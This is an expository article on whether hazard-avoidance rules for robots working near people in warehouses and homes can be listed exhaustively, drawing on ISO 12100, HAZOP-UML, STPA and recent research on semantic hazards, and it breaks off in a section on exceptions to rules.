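# Whether hazard-avoidance rules for robots working near people can be specified exhaustively

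## What a hazard-avoidance rule is and what it would mean for the rules to be complete

A hazard-avoidance rule is a condition that a robot's control system enforces to keep the robot from hurting people nearby, such as "stop the arm when a person comes within half a metre." For industrial robots, engineers usually develop these rules before anyone uses the machine, by listing the ways it could cause injury and choosing a protective measure for each. This is harder in homes and hospitals, where the surroundings change from hour to hour and people may give a robot instructions in ordinary language. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether anyone can complete the list in such places, and about what to rely on if nobody can.

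### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity. These definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards of any kind, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard for machine designers, known as ISO 12100. A moving robot arm is a hazard even in an empty room. The risk depends on how often people come near it, how likely it is to hit them, whether they could get out of the way and how bad the injury would be.

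The two documents define harm differently. The ISO/IEC definition includes damage to property and the environment, while the machinery standard covers only injury and damage to people's health and leaves domestic animals out of its scope. The difference hardly matters in a factory, but in a home, a robot that shuts a microwave door on a cat has caused no harm under the machinery standard's definition. Two engineers using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same list of hazards is complete.

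ISO/IEC rank protective measures in order of preference, with a change of design first (a lighter arm, a slower motor), then safeguards, then information for the user. A safeguard is either a guard, meaning a physical barrier such as a fence, or a protective device such as a light curtain, which stops the machine when somebody breaks a beam. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures, and ISO/IEC assume that some always does. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They use "safe" to mean protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", and caution against the everyday reading of the word as protected from all hazards. A machine can therefore be safe in their sense and still have a hazard that nobody recognised.

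### From a hazard to a rule

A list of hazards does not stop a robot. Somebody has to turn each entry into a safety constraint, a condition that the robot's behaviour must satisfy. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, do this by inverting the dangerous condition: "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards". They also write constraints for the case where prevention has failed. If aircraft do come too close, the system must detect it and act to prevent a collision. (They use "hazard" for the dangerous condition itself, where the ISO documents use it for the source of the danger.)

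Suppose a robot arm shares a floor with workers. The hazard is the moving arm, and the dangerous state is the arm moving fast while a person stands within its reach. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The designer sets a threshold, say half a metre, and a response, which is to stop the arm when someone comes closer than that. Without a sensor, a threshold and a response, the designer has identified a danger but has not specified a rule. This rule is an example of speed and separation monitoring, which means slowing or stopping a robot according to its measured distance from a person.

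Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote a small program of this type in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs about programs. The designer sets four thresholds: a warning distance, a stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum contact force. The program receives the current distance, speed and force, the robot's mode, and whether a person or an emergency signal is present. It first uses distance to rate the situation as safe, warning or danger. Excess speed raises a safe rating to warning, excess force raises the rating to danger, and an emergency signal overrides everything. The result determines whether the robot carries on, slows down, makes a protective stop or makes an emergency stop. Rashid proved that, for every choice of thresholds and every combination of readings, the program lets the robot carry on only when the rating is safe and never picks a harsher response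 than its policy requires.

The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the logic. Rashid leaves the sensing and the choice of thresholds to whoever applies the program, and has not yet run it on a physical robot. The theorem holds for any thresholds, even a stop distance of one millimetre. None of the readings describes what is in the gripper, so the program treats a robot carrying a knife the same as one carrying a sponge if their distance, speed and force are the same.

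Sensors can also create hazards. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual for US workplace-safety inspectors, describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the signal, so the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. The rule to resume when the beam is clear probably worked as written.

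### A warehouse and a kitchen

A robot that moves bins between racks and a conveyor in a warehouse works in a fixed setting, where the company running the site decides in advance what the tasks are, what the bins look like and who may walk where. A robot that helps in a family kitchen works in an open setting, where tasks, objects and people change in ways the designer did not specify. ISO/IEC note that employers can often control risk through training, procedures and protective equipment, but that this might not happen in a home.

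Most of the warehouse hazards below follow OSHA's categories. The kitchen hazards come mainly from two papers. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) surveys the dangers of robots that accept open-ended tasks. Chang, Yang and colleagues built 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator to test robot models (*Look Before You Jump In*, 2026).

| Setting | Hazard | What the control system has to establish |
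|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | The robot drives into a worker, or its arm strikes one | Distance to the person, speed |
| Warehouse | A hand gets caught between a bin and the rack | Position of the hand, contact force |
| Warehouse | The gripper fails and a bin falls | Grip, load, whether anyone is below |
| Warehouse | The robot restarts while someone is servicing it | Whether a person is inside the guarded area |
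| Warehouse | The power supply gives a worker a shock | Whether the power is off and locked out |
| Warehouse | A bin of solvent tips over and leaks | What is in the bin |
| Kitchen | The arm strikes someone reaching for the same cup | Distance, speed, force |
| Kitchen | The robot closes the microwave door on a cat | Whether anything is in the door's path |
| Kitchen | The robot puts a tissue box on a lit burner | That the box can burn and the burner is on |
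| Kitchen | The robot leaves medicine within a baby's reach | What the bottle holds, who is nearby, how far they can reach |
| Kitchen | The robot cleans with bleach and ammonia together | What each bottle holds and what the two produce |
| Kitchen | The robot serves peanuts to someone with an allergy | Who is eating, and their medical history |

Some of these hazards can be described by positions, speeds and forces alone. Sinha and colleagues call avoiding them physical safety, which they define as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. If x(t) is the physical state at time t and F is the set of unsafe states, physical safety requires that x(t) ∉ F at every t. For a stop-distance rule, F contains every state in which the arm is moving and a person is closer than the threshold.

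The tissue box, the medicine and the peanuts are semantic hazards, which depend on what things are and what they are for. The formula still makes sense for them, but somebody would have to build a state x that records "can burn", "is medicine" and "is allergic", and keep it up to date as the scene changes. Sinha and colleagues consider this extremely challenging.

They also think there is no sharp line between the two kinds, and describe a spectrum based on how much the judgment depends on context and how long the harm takes to occur. The arm hits someone immediately, while the medicine bottle may do no harm until hours after the robot has left the room. The microwave door falls in between. A sensor can detect that something is in the door's path without identifying it, and a rule that stops the door for any object, whether a cat or a sponge, causes little inconvenience. A similar rule wouldn't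 work for the stove, because banning all objects from a lit burner would also prevent cooking.

Semantic hazards also occur in warehouses, as the bin of solvent shows. But the warehouse company can ban solvents, or barcode every bin so that the robot can look up what is inside, while a family will not barcode its groceries.

### Robots that take tasks their designers never saw

An ordinary industrial robot repeats a program, and OSHA describes its movements as predictable as long as the items it works on and its environment stay the same. Two kinds of model let robots do more than repeat a fixed program. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and answers in text, and it can direct a robot by calling motion tools. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the VLM received camera images and an instruction such as "close the microwave", and replied with up to three commands at a time,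 such as to pick something up at a chosen point in the image, place it, rotate the gripper or refuse. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns the camera images and the instruction directly into arm movements. The VLAs in those tests could not refuse in words, and the closest they could come was to stay still.

In both cases the user can ask for something the designer never considered. If the user commands the robot to place an object at a given point, a program can check the command before the arm moves. A stream of small arm movements reveals less about the intended result, so a program enforcing a rule about medicine and babies would have to infer where the bottle is heading.

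One response is to list hazards when each command arrives rather than in advance. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model carries out a hazard analysis on each command, checking the task, the environment and the user for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, twelve combinations in all. If a command passes the safety checks, the system produces "safety contracts" that a monitor can use while the robot works. Standards committees have also started to adjust. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft second edition of ISO 12100, keeps the definitions of hazard and risk but adds a reference to the self-evolving behaviour of AI to its clause on identifying hazards. It was still a draft in the summer of 2026, when the German listing, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), gave 14 September as the end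 of the public enquiry.

### What "exhaustive" can mean

An exhaustive specification is a set of rules that covers every hazard the robot can meet in its stated conditions of use. In ISO's procedure, designers first define the limits of the machine, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then consider hazards. Completeness is always relative to those limits. A warehouse company can write limits that exclude many situations, while a description such as "helps in the kitchen" excludes almost none.

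Even with the limits settled, people use "exhaustive" in at least three ways, which can be called listing, enforcement and coverage.

A list of hazards is complete when it includes every hazard. How hard this is to achieve depends on the level of detail. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards for a whole system, since longer lists are difficult to review and make gaps harder to spot. A list with the single entry "the robot injures someone" covers every injury but is too general to be useful. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in their hazards for much the same reason. A claim to have listed every hazard therefore means little until the level of detail is fixed.

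Enforcement is complete when every hazard on the list has a working rule, with a sensor, a threshold and a response. While building their test, Chang and colleagues found that a program could not check for some of the hazards they had listed. They collected 57 candidate types of household hazard from safety standards and insurance surveys, and kept 17. They merged duplicates and dropped hazards that a robot arm could not cause, such as structural collapse. They also dropped hazards such as gas leaks and burning clothes, because objects in the simulator have no temperature, contents or damage for a program to check. Real robots have similar limits on what they can check. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot told to wash a cup. The robot can complete every movement without showing that the cup is clean, because cleanliness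 needs its own observable criterion, as does "contains peanuts".

Coverage is complete when every situation has a rule that gives an acceptable response, even if nobody named the hazard. Fences work this way, and so does power and force limiting, which means designing or controlling a robot so that contact with a person stays below set force and pressure limits. If the limits hold, they protect a visitor who leans across the arm to reach a light switch, even though nobody listed that situation. Rashid's program also gives an answer for every state it can represent. It still gives an answer when a situation involves something it cannot represent, but that answer is sometimes wrong. For example, if the robot slowly mixes bleach and ammonia with nobody in range, the program classifies the situation as safe and the robot continues.

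Much of the disagreement comes from mixing these up. An engineer who signs off a warehouse installation as fully analysed is talking about listing and enforcement within narrow limits. Sinha and colleagues are talking about listing in an open setting when they call it infeasible to enumerate the "long tail" of semantic constraints. Both can be right. Someone who answers that force limits make the list unnecessary is making a claim about coverage, which can be tested by looking for harms that involve no contact with the robot.

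There are five main views on what designers should do:

- A complete list is possible for a fixed task, because the designer controls the tasks, the objects and people's access, and can work through them with a systematic hazard analysis.
- Open settings defeat any list, because objects, people and instructions combine in more ways than anyone can foresee.
- People and robots should stay apart, with the robot confined to a bounded workspace, a marked-off volume in which it moves only while people are outside.
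- A few physical limits on speed, distance and force, enforced around whatever software controls the robot, can replace most of the list.
- Robots should learn what is dangerous, using constraints inferred from data, human feedback or a trained model in place of rules that somebody wrote by hand.

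## The case that a complete list is possible for a fixed task

Safety engineers who defend complete lists start with the designer's declared conditions of use. Nobody could list every hazard of robot arms in general, but a company can state that a particular arm will move specified bins between a rack and a conveyor, that trained staff will work near it, and that a technician will service it once a month. An engineer can then go through the tasks, objects and people one at a time and write down how each could lead to an injury under those conditions. On this view, a gap in the list is a mistake that a reviewer could have caught, and does not prove that a complete list was impossible.

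### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

Machine designers can do this work with the procedure in ISO 12100, the general machinery standard. The designer sets the limits of the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each, decides whether it needs reducing, reduces it if so, and repeats the process. The 2010 edition is still current, and the draft revision of October 2025 keeps its main steps.

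The limits cover use, space and time. Use limits include the operating modes, the operators' training and who else might come near, including visitors and children. Space limits include the arm's range of movement and the room people need around it, and time limits include the working life of parts that wear out. Designers can add others, such as which materials the machine handles or whether it can work outdoors. The warehouse robot might be limited to handling closed bins of dry goods up to 20 kilograms in one indoor aisle, around trained staff and occasional escorted visitors.

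Next, the designer looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from transport and installation to scrapping. ISO's minimum list has fifteen kinds of task, including programming, clearing a jam, restarting after an unplanned stop and cleaning. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies indicating that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming or maintenance. OSHA's model assessment includes changing a lamp above the robot, because whoever does it has to enter the robot's workspace. The designer also has to consider malfunctions, such as a power fault, a software error or a damaged floor, and hazards unrelated to any task, such as lightning.

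To estimate a risk, the designer rates each of the factors it depends on. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, who assessed mobile robots on construction sites, write the result as four ratings:

RISK = {⟨G, F, O, P⟩}

G is the gravity of the injury, F the frequency and length of exposure, O the probability that the event occurs, and P the possibility of avoiding or limiting the damage. A flow chart turns the four ratings into a single index. For a worker who frees jammed bins by hand, G would be high because the robot's arm could crush a hand, and F would be high if bins jam several times a shift. ISO warns designers not to take an absence of recorded accidents as a sign of low risk.

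Risk reduction follows the order of preference in the ISO/IEC guide: changing the design, then adding safeguards, then warning people. ISO prefers this order because built-in features are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail, workers can bypass them, and people may not follow instructions. For the jammed bins, the designer could first widen the gap between bin and rack so that it cannot crush a hand. If the rack does not allow that, the designer could add a gate that stops the arm whenever somebody opens it, with a warning label as the last option.

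Each measure can create new hazards, which the designer has to check for, add to the list and deal with. OSHA describes an accident in which a robot pinned a worker against a post that the accident report called a "safety pole".

The process ends when the designer has considered all operating conditions, reduced every risk to a tolerable level and told users what risk remains. According to IBF Solutions' slides on the revision, *ISO 12100 evolution and conflict with regulation* (2026), France finds the draft's definition of "tolerable" too vague and fears that manufacturers will use it to accept risks they could have reduced. This objection concerns how far to reduce a known risk and does not affect the search for hazards.

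### Standard hazard lists and foreseeable misuse

Designers can use existing lists instead of trying to think of every hazard themselves. ISO's draft contains tables of typical hazards, and many kinds of machine have their own standard, called a type-C standard, in which experts have identified the significant hazards and prescribed measures against them. The designer checks whether the standard's scope fits the machine and whether it covers all the machine's significant hazards. If it does, the designer can apply the prescribed measures without estimating each risk again. Any hazard the standard leaves out needs a full assessment.

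Standard lists let engineers learn from other people's experience. An engineer who has never seen a ruptured air hose whip around will find it among OSHA's robot hazards. But the lists can't describe a particular site. OSHA wants a separate assessment for each robot installation in a plant, even when the equipment is identical, because one robot may stand next to a wall and another next to a walkway.

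The declared use also has to include some behaviour that the designer does not want. ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples include reflexes when something goes wrong, carelessness, taking the easiest route through a task and pressure to keep the machine running. Designers also have to consider why somebody might defeat a safeguard, for instance because it slows production. If opening the gate in the warehouse means a ten-minute restart, it is predictable that a worker will reach around the gate to free a bin, so that hazard belongs on the list.

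The assessment excludes illegal misuse and behaviour that is not readily predictable. This keeps the list finite, but it also makes completeness easier to claim than it should be. After an accident, a designer can argue that nobody could have predicted what the worker did. That argument gets weaker each time a similar accident happens, because ISO tells designers to consult the accident history of similar machines, and behaviour that has already injured someone elsewhere is hard to call unpredictable.

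### Guide words and HAZOP-UML

Once the tasks are listed, analysts still have to work out what might go wrong in each one. The process industries have used the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for this since the 1970s. Analysts combine each parameter of a process, such as temperature or flow, with a fixed set of guide words. "Temperature" with "more" gives overheating, and "flow" with "reverse" gives a product running backwards through the plant. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what would protect against it.

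A robot that works with people has no obvious counterpart to temperature and flow. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes the parameters from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), which software engineers use to describe systems. A use case describes one thing the robot is used for and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages that pass between person and robot, such as button presses, spoken words or a push on a handle. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them. The analyst applies the guide words to every element of these diagrams.

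One of Guiochet's examples is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps patients in care centres to stand up, walk and sit down. Standing up has nine conditions, one of which is that the battery holds enough charge to finish the task and help the patient sit down again. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a case where the robot starts lifting with too little charge and stops partway, and the patient loses balance or falls. The analyst recommended working out the worst-case power consumption in advance and relying on the lower end of the charge estimate. With "other than", the battery has enough charge but the robot registers it as low and doesn't start, which only confuses the patient.

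Six guide words apply to conditions, so nine conditions give 54 combinations. For messages, Guiochet's table pairs guide words with attributes such as timing, recipient and content, and has 29 pairs. A model with c conditions and m messages therefore gives the analyst this many combinations to examine:

6c + 29m

The main argument for a complete search is that the number of combinations grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and a reviewer can check that the analyst has dealt with each one.

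Take a use case in which the warehouse robot moves a bin from the rack to the conveyor. Suppose it has three conditions: nobody is in the aisle, the bin weighs no more than 20 kilograms, and the gripper has hold of the bin. There are two messages. The warehouse software sends an order with the height of the shelf, and a worker signals that a jam is clear. That makes 76 combinations, including these six:

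| Part of the model | Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: nobody is in the aisle | No | The robot starts without checking the aisle | The robot strikes a worker | Block the start until the scanner reports a clear aisle |
| Condition: nobody is in the aisle | Late | The check finishes after the arm has started to move | The arm hits someone who was already there | Finish the check before releasing the brakes |
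| Condition: the bin weighs 20 kg or less | Other than | The robot registers a heavy bin as light | The bin slips and falls on a foot | Measure the load again at the start of the lift |
| Message: order with shelf height | More | The height in the order is too great | The bin hits the shelf above and knocks goods down | Compare each order with a map of the rack |
| Message: the jam is clear | Before | The worker sends the signal too early | The arm crushes a hand that is still in the rack | Accept the signal only from outside the closed gate |
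| Message: the jam is clear | As well as | The signal also reaches a second robot | The second robot restarts beside somebody | Give each robot its own reset button |

Guiochet reports on three projects. Besides MIRAS there was PHRIENDS, a mobile robot arm that works with people in workshops and factories, and SAPHARI, a similar machine that carries boxes of parts between shelves and workstations in an area open to workers. A single analyst did most of the work on each project in less than half a month, and robotics and domain experts then checked the results. The totals for use cases and sequence diagrams together were:

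| Project | Conditions | Messages | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAS | 45 | 52 | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| PHRIENDS | 39 | 91 | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| SAPHARI | 54 | 122 | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

MIRAS also allows a comparison with a less systematic method, a workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts that found six hazards. HAZOP-UML found those six and ten more, including that the walker could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The analyst also examined another 215 deviations in the state machine and found no hazard that the other diagrams had missed. This is some evidence that the list was nearly complete for the model, because if many hazards had still been missing, the extra search should have found some. It is weaker evidence about the real walker, because all three diagrams came from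 the same project and probably share the same omissions. Guiochet also did not compare the list with accidents in use.

The results also seem to depend a good deal on the analyst. The PHRIENDS analyst could interpret 45% of the deviations considered and the SAPHARI analyst only 6%, although the two robots did similar work. Guiochet accepts that analysts read the guide words differently, but argues that it does not matter which word leads to a hazard as long as one of them does. This looks right for the most obvious hazards. In MIRAS, 98 deviations led to a fall caused by the robot, so the analyst could have overlooked dozens and still listed the fall. But only one deviation led to the problem with medical staff, and an analyst who overlooked that deviation would have missed the hazard.

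### STPA and unsafe commands

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Nancy Leveson's method for finding hazards in the way people and software control a system. The *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed. Checking each part for possible failures would miss these accidents.

The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and where the system ends. The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. In the warehouse, the software sends orders to the robot's controller, the controller commands the motors, and a scanner reports to the controller whether anyone is in the aisle. A worker can also command the controller by pressing the reset button. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic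 Process Analysis*, gives four ways, which would look like this in the warehouse:

- Nobody gives a command that safety requires. A worker enters the aisle and the controller sends no stop.
- The command is itself unsafe. The controller tells the arm to resume while a hand is in the rack.
- A command that could be safe comes too early or too late. The stop reaches the motors when the arm is already too close to halt in time.
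- The command ends too soon or lasts too long. The controller holds the arm still, but releases it before the worker has stepped out.

The analyst turns each unsafe command into a safety constraint, such as "the controller must not release the arm while anyone is in the aisle". In the last step, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could arise. Thomas writes that controllers use a process model, a stored picture of the thing they control, and notes that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong.

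The accident with the light-beam reflector in the previous section fits this description. As far as OSHA's account goes, no part was broken. The controller allowed movement when the beam was clear, but the worker who had just cleaned the reflector was still within reach. A search for broken parts would probably have missed this hazard. An analyst using STPA would ask what the controller is designed to infer from a clear beam, and when that inference could be false.

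STPA adds a check on the assumptions in the design. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, includes flawed assumptions, missing design requirements and human confusion among the causes it can help to anticipate. Guiochet considers STPA closely related to HAZOP-UML, except that STPA concentrates on chains of cause and effect, while HAZOP-UML only identifies hazards. Guiochet also objects that STPA does not model scenarios of use and that it treats users as controllers, which is unclear for human-robot interaction. For example, a patient leaning on a walker is partly giving it a command and partly acting as its load. An engineer could use HAZOP-UML for the contact between person and robot and STPA for the software behind it.

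Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more than older methods. Kim's *STPA to Subsea*, a presentation on applying the method to undersea equipment, summarises a trial by the Japanese space agency on an unmanned spacecraft. STPA found everything found by a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could produce it. STPA also found further scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. As with MIRAS, the comparison doesn't show how much both methods missed.

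Completeness is harder to check in the last step than in the one before. A reviewer can see whether the analyst has asked all four questions about every command, but there is no fixed number of ways an unsafe command could arise. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for this step, which is meant to help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers check completeness and find gaps. The earlier procedure seems not to have done this well enough.

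### What the model leaves out

An analyst using HAZOP-UML can show that they have applied every relevant guide word to every condition and message in the model. Neither HAZOP-UML nor STPA has a similar test for whether the model contains everything that matters. The warehouse use case does not cover what is in the bins, so none of its 76 combinations leads to the leaking solvent from the earlier table of hazards. If the designer adds the condition that every bin holds only approved goods, the guide word "other than" leads directly to the solvent.

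Guiochet acknowledges that the method's diagrams do not describe the surroundings, such as the lighting, which could change the consequences of a deviation. The method also leaves hazards such as electric shock and explosion to existing standards. Guiochet considers the guide words sufficient to find all the major hazards, but says that this cannot be formally proved and that no single technique can find every hazard.

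Some omissions are correct at first but become wrong later. The PHRIENDS analyst left out the guide words about messages going to the wrong recipient because the model had one robot and one person. If the factory later bought a second robot, a reset signal could restart the wrong machine, as in the last row of the warehouse table, and nobody would have examined that hazard.

STPA depends on its first step in the same way. *Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs*, a trade article in Electronic Design, points out that analysts must decide at the start what belongs to the system, what belongs to its environment and which losses to prevent. If they leave out a kind of loss, the later steps will not cover it.

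*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much the choice of losses matters. The researchers applied guide words to Ari, a humanoid assistive robot, to look for ethical hazards instead of injuries. Ari can offer a video call when the user seems lonely, and the guide word "more" led them to the hazard that its prompts could make users doubt their own feelings. A designer who counted only physical injury as harm would have had no reason to look for this hazard. It is also missing from BS 8611, a British standard with one of the few broad lists of ethical hazards for robots. The study is a demonstration and can't show how many such hazards there are, because the five participants were the researchers themselves and had time for only some of the guide words and functions.

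### Narrowing the use and updating the list

Engineers can reply that the company can change the workplace to match the model. Besides banning solvents, it can allow only one robot in each aisle, fence the rack, or accept only bins that a machine has weighed. Each restriction removes situations that the list would otherwise have to cover.

Belzile and colleagues applied this approach to a small wheeled robot on a construction site, a setting much less fixed than a warehouse. They first used questionnaires, interviews, site visits, photographs and videos to find out what the robot would encounter, then listed the hazards. Their measures include slower speeds and sensitive bumpers on the robot. Many of the others change the site: marked routes for pedestrians, a supervisor for workers' movements, fewer office staff on site and an inspection before the workers arrive. These changes make the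 site more predictable, but they take some staff time and somewhat restrict people's movement.

A restriction has to work in practice, though. ISO tells designers to take into account that training, competence rules and other organisational measures are less reliable than proven technical ones. The rule on foreseeable misuse also limits what a designer can exclude through written instructions. If busy warehouse staff can be expected to put a bottle of solvent in a bin, the designer must keep solvent on the list even if the manual forbids it. A scanner that rejects any bin without an approved barcode would be more effective than the manual, although staff could still put the wrong thing in an approved bin.

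Engineers rely on review for whatever remains. OSHA wants employers to monitor the work after it starts and to stop it immediately if a measure proves ineffective or workers do not follow it. The team then revises the assessment, validates it again and retrains the workers before the job continues. HAZOP-UML helps with updates because each line of its tables refers to a particular part of a diagram, so an engineer who changes the diagram can see which lines to redo. It also produces a list of the analyst's assumptions, which experts must confirm.

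After all this, engineers can reasonably claim that they have systematically searched a stated version of the use for hazards, and that neither they nor their reviewers know of a remaining gap. This is weaker than an exhaustive specification, which would have to cover hazards that nobody has recognised. The weaker claim is still valuable in a warehouse, where the company controls what enters the aisle, changes to the work are infrequent enough to review one by one, and somebody has the authority to stop the robot. Even there, reviewers can add an overlooked hazard to the list only after somebody has noticed it, and sometimes the first sign is an injury.

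## The case that open settings defeat any list

A family controls its kitchen much less than a company controls a warehouse aisle. Somebody buys a new appliance, a guest leaves a handbag on the counter, or a toddler empties a cupboard onto the floor. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, conclude that in such places a designer "cannot simply provide a set of precise safety rules upfront", because the robot is likely to meet situations nobody knew about beforehand. They count homes, offices and warehouses among these places, though an engineer with a well-run warehouse would dispute the last.

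There are four separate arguments for this conclusion, based on the number of combinations, the role of context, the open-endedness of exceptions and side effects, and the vagueness of words. Some are much stronger than others.

### Combinations of objects

Many household hazards come from two things together, such as a tissue box and a lit burner, or bleach and ammonia. Suppose a home contains 200 kinds of object. The number of pairs is

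200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

and the number of triples is

200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400

An analyst who spent ten seconds on each triple would need about two years of full-time work. These figures also leave out the states objects can be in. A burner can be on or off, and a pan can be empty, full of water or full of hot oil. If every object had three states that mattered, there would be 179,100 pairs and about 35 million triples, and the same analyst would need about fifty years.

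The number of combinations is less damaging than it looks, because one rule can cover many of them. If 60 of the 200 objects can burn and five give off heat, the rule "put nothing flammable on a heat source" covers 300 pairs. It also covers any flammable object the family buys later. Law relies on general rules too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart writes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, that law must mostly refer to classes of people, acts, things and circumstances, since nobody could give every individual separate directions.

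Hart adds that such laws work only if people can generally recognise which things belong to the class. A robot applying the burner rule must likewise judge whether the mat in its gripper is silicone or plastic, and whether a hob that was just switched off is still hot. The rule shortens the list, but the robot now needs knowledge that a list of named pairs would have supplied.

A little evidence suggests that recognition is the harder part. Ravichandran and colleagues built a system that infers rules from camera images and keeps a robot out of areas it judges unsafe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. The result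 fits the argument, but 30 trials with one system can't settle the matter.

The number of possible combinations defeats only a list that names each one separately, and few safety engineers would try to write such a list. The argument is stronger when no rule about a class of objects predicts the danger. For example, a lamp and a glass pitcher are both harmless on a table, and no sensible rule forbids having them there together.

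### The same act in different circumstances

In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a user asks a household robot to move a desk lamp. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before, and its planned path keeps the arm clear of everything on the table. But the lamp's cord has caught around the handle of a pitcher near the table's edge. When the robot lifts the lamp, the cord drags the pitcher off the table, although the arm never touches it.

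Whether an action is dangerous can depend on its context. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, points out that pouring from a kettle involves the same tilt, flow and trajectory whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Sinha and colleagues note that handing a one-year-old an uncut blueberry is dangerous, and that turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. Barez contrasts kitchens with roads, where traffic laws, lights and predictable geometry let engineers anticipate much of what a self-driving car will meet.

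Their claim that enumerating semantic constraints is infeasible is based on these examples, without a count or a proof. Once somebody has thought of each example, it is easy to turn it into a rule, such as "cut up small round food before giving it to a young child". Rules that depend on context are longer, but they can still be written. If the safety of an act depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible circumstances, but the rule only has to mention the facts that make a difference.

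The designer's main difficulty is knowing in advance which facts will matter. For most lamps, the route of the cord does not. An analyst could add a check for whether the cord has caught on anything, another for whether anything is standing on it, and similar checks for tablecloths, headphone leads and shopping bags with long handles. A broader rule, "do not move anything that would pull something else over", covers all these cases, but the robot then has to work out which objects would pull others over.

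Tsai and colleagues describe three ways in which a robot can lose a protection even though each component works as designed. In the lamp example, the robot misreads the context. It checks the distance between the arm and the pitcher, which is the wrong thing to check.

A robot's record of past events can also be incomplete or out of date. Suppose a robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, a user asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the camera cannot show whether any paint remains, and the task record may list it as "cleaned" because the robot completed a rinsing step. The rule "do not reuse a dirty cloth" is correct, and existing software can track such a rule from one action to the next, but the software assumes that its information about the cloth is right. Tsai and colleagues want the robot to keep the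 restriction until it has evidence that this cloth is clean.

A robot can recognise a danger too late to respond safely. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller did not account for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller did account for the liquid, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. If the liquid is hot, a stop distance set for an empty cup is wrong for a full one, because the stop could scald the person it was meant to protect.

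The water experiment is real, but the lamp and the cloth are thought experiments, and the paper is a position paper with no new results. The examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The lamp and cloth failures also have different causes. In the lamp case, the designer may never have thought of the hazard. In the cloth case, the designer has listed the hazard and written the rule, but the robot cannot tell whether the rule applies. Sinha and colleagues describe another case of this kind, in which a robot with no sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it. More thorough hazard analysis would not help there, although a better sensor might.

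Tsai and colleagues define open-world safety as keeping "specified safety requirements" in unfamiliar situations, so they accept that requirements can be written down. In their example, a robot carrying a hot drink must not spill it on a person or a dog. This requirement is short and applies in every home, but they doubt that anyone can work out in advance what a robot must do to meet it in each home, with each load and after each interruption. Safety filters check each proposed action and change or block it if it would break a constraint. Tsai and colleagues observe that most of these filters are designed on the assumption that the relevant hazards are already known.

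### Exceptions to a rule

Artificial intelligence researchers met a version of this difficulty long before household robots, when they tried to write common sense as sentences of logic. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, called part of it the qualification problem. However many conditions a programmer adds to a rule, somebody can think of another. For example, a person can cross a river in a rowing boat if the boat has oars and does not leak, but it also needs rowlocks that fit the oars.

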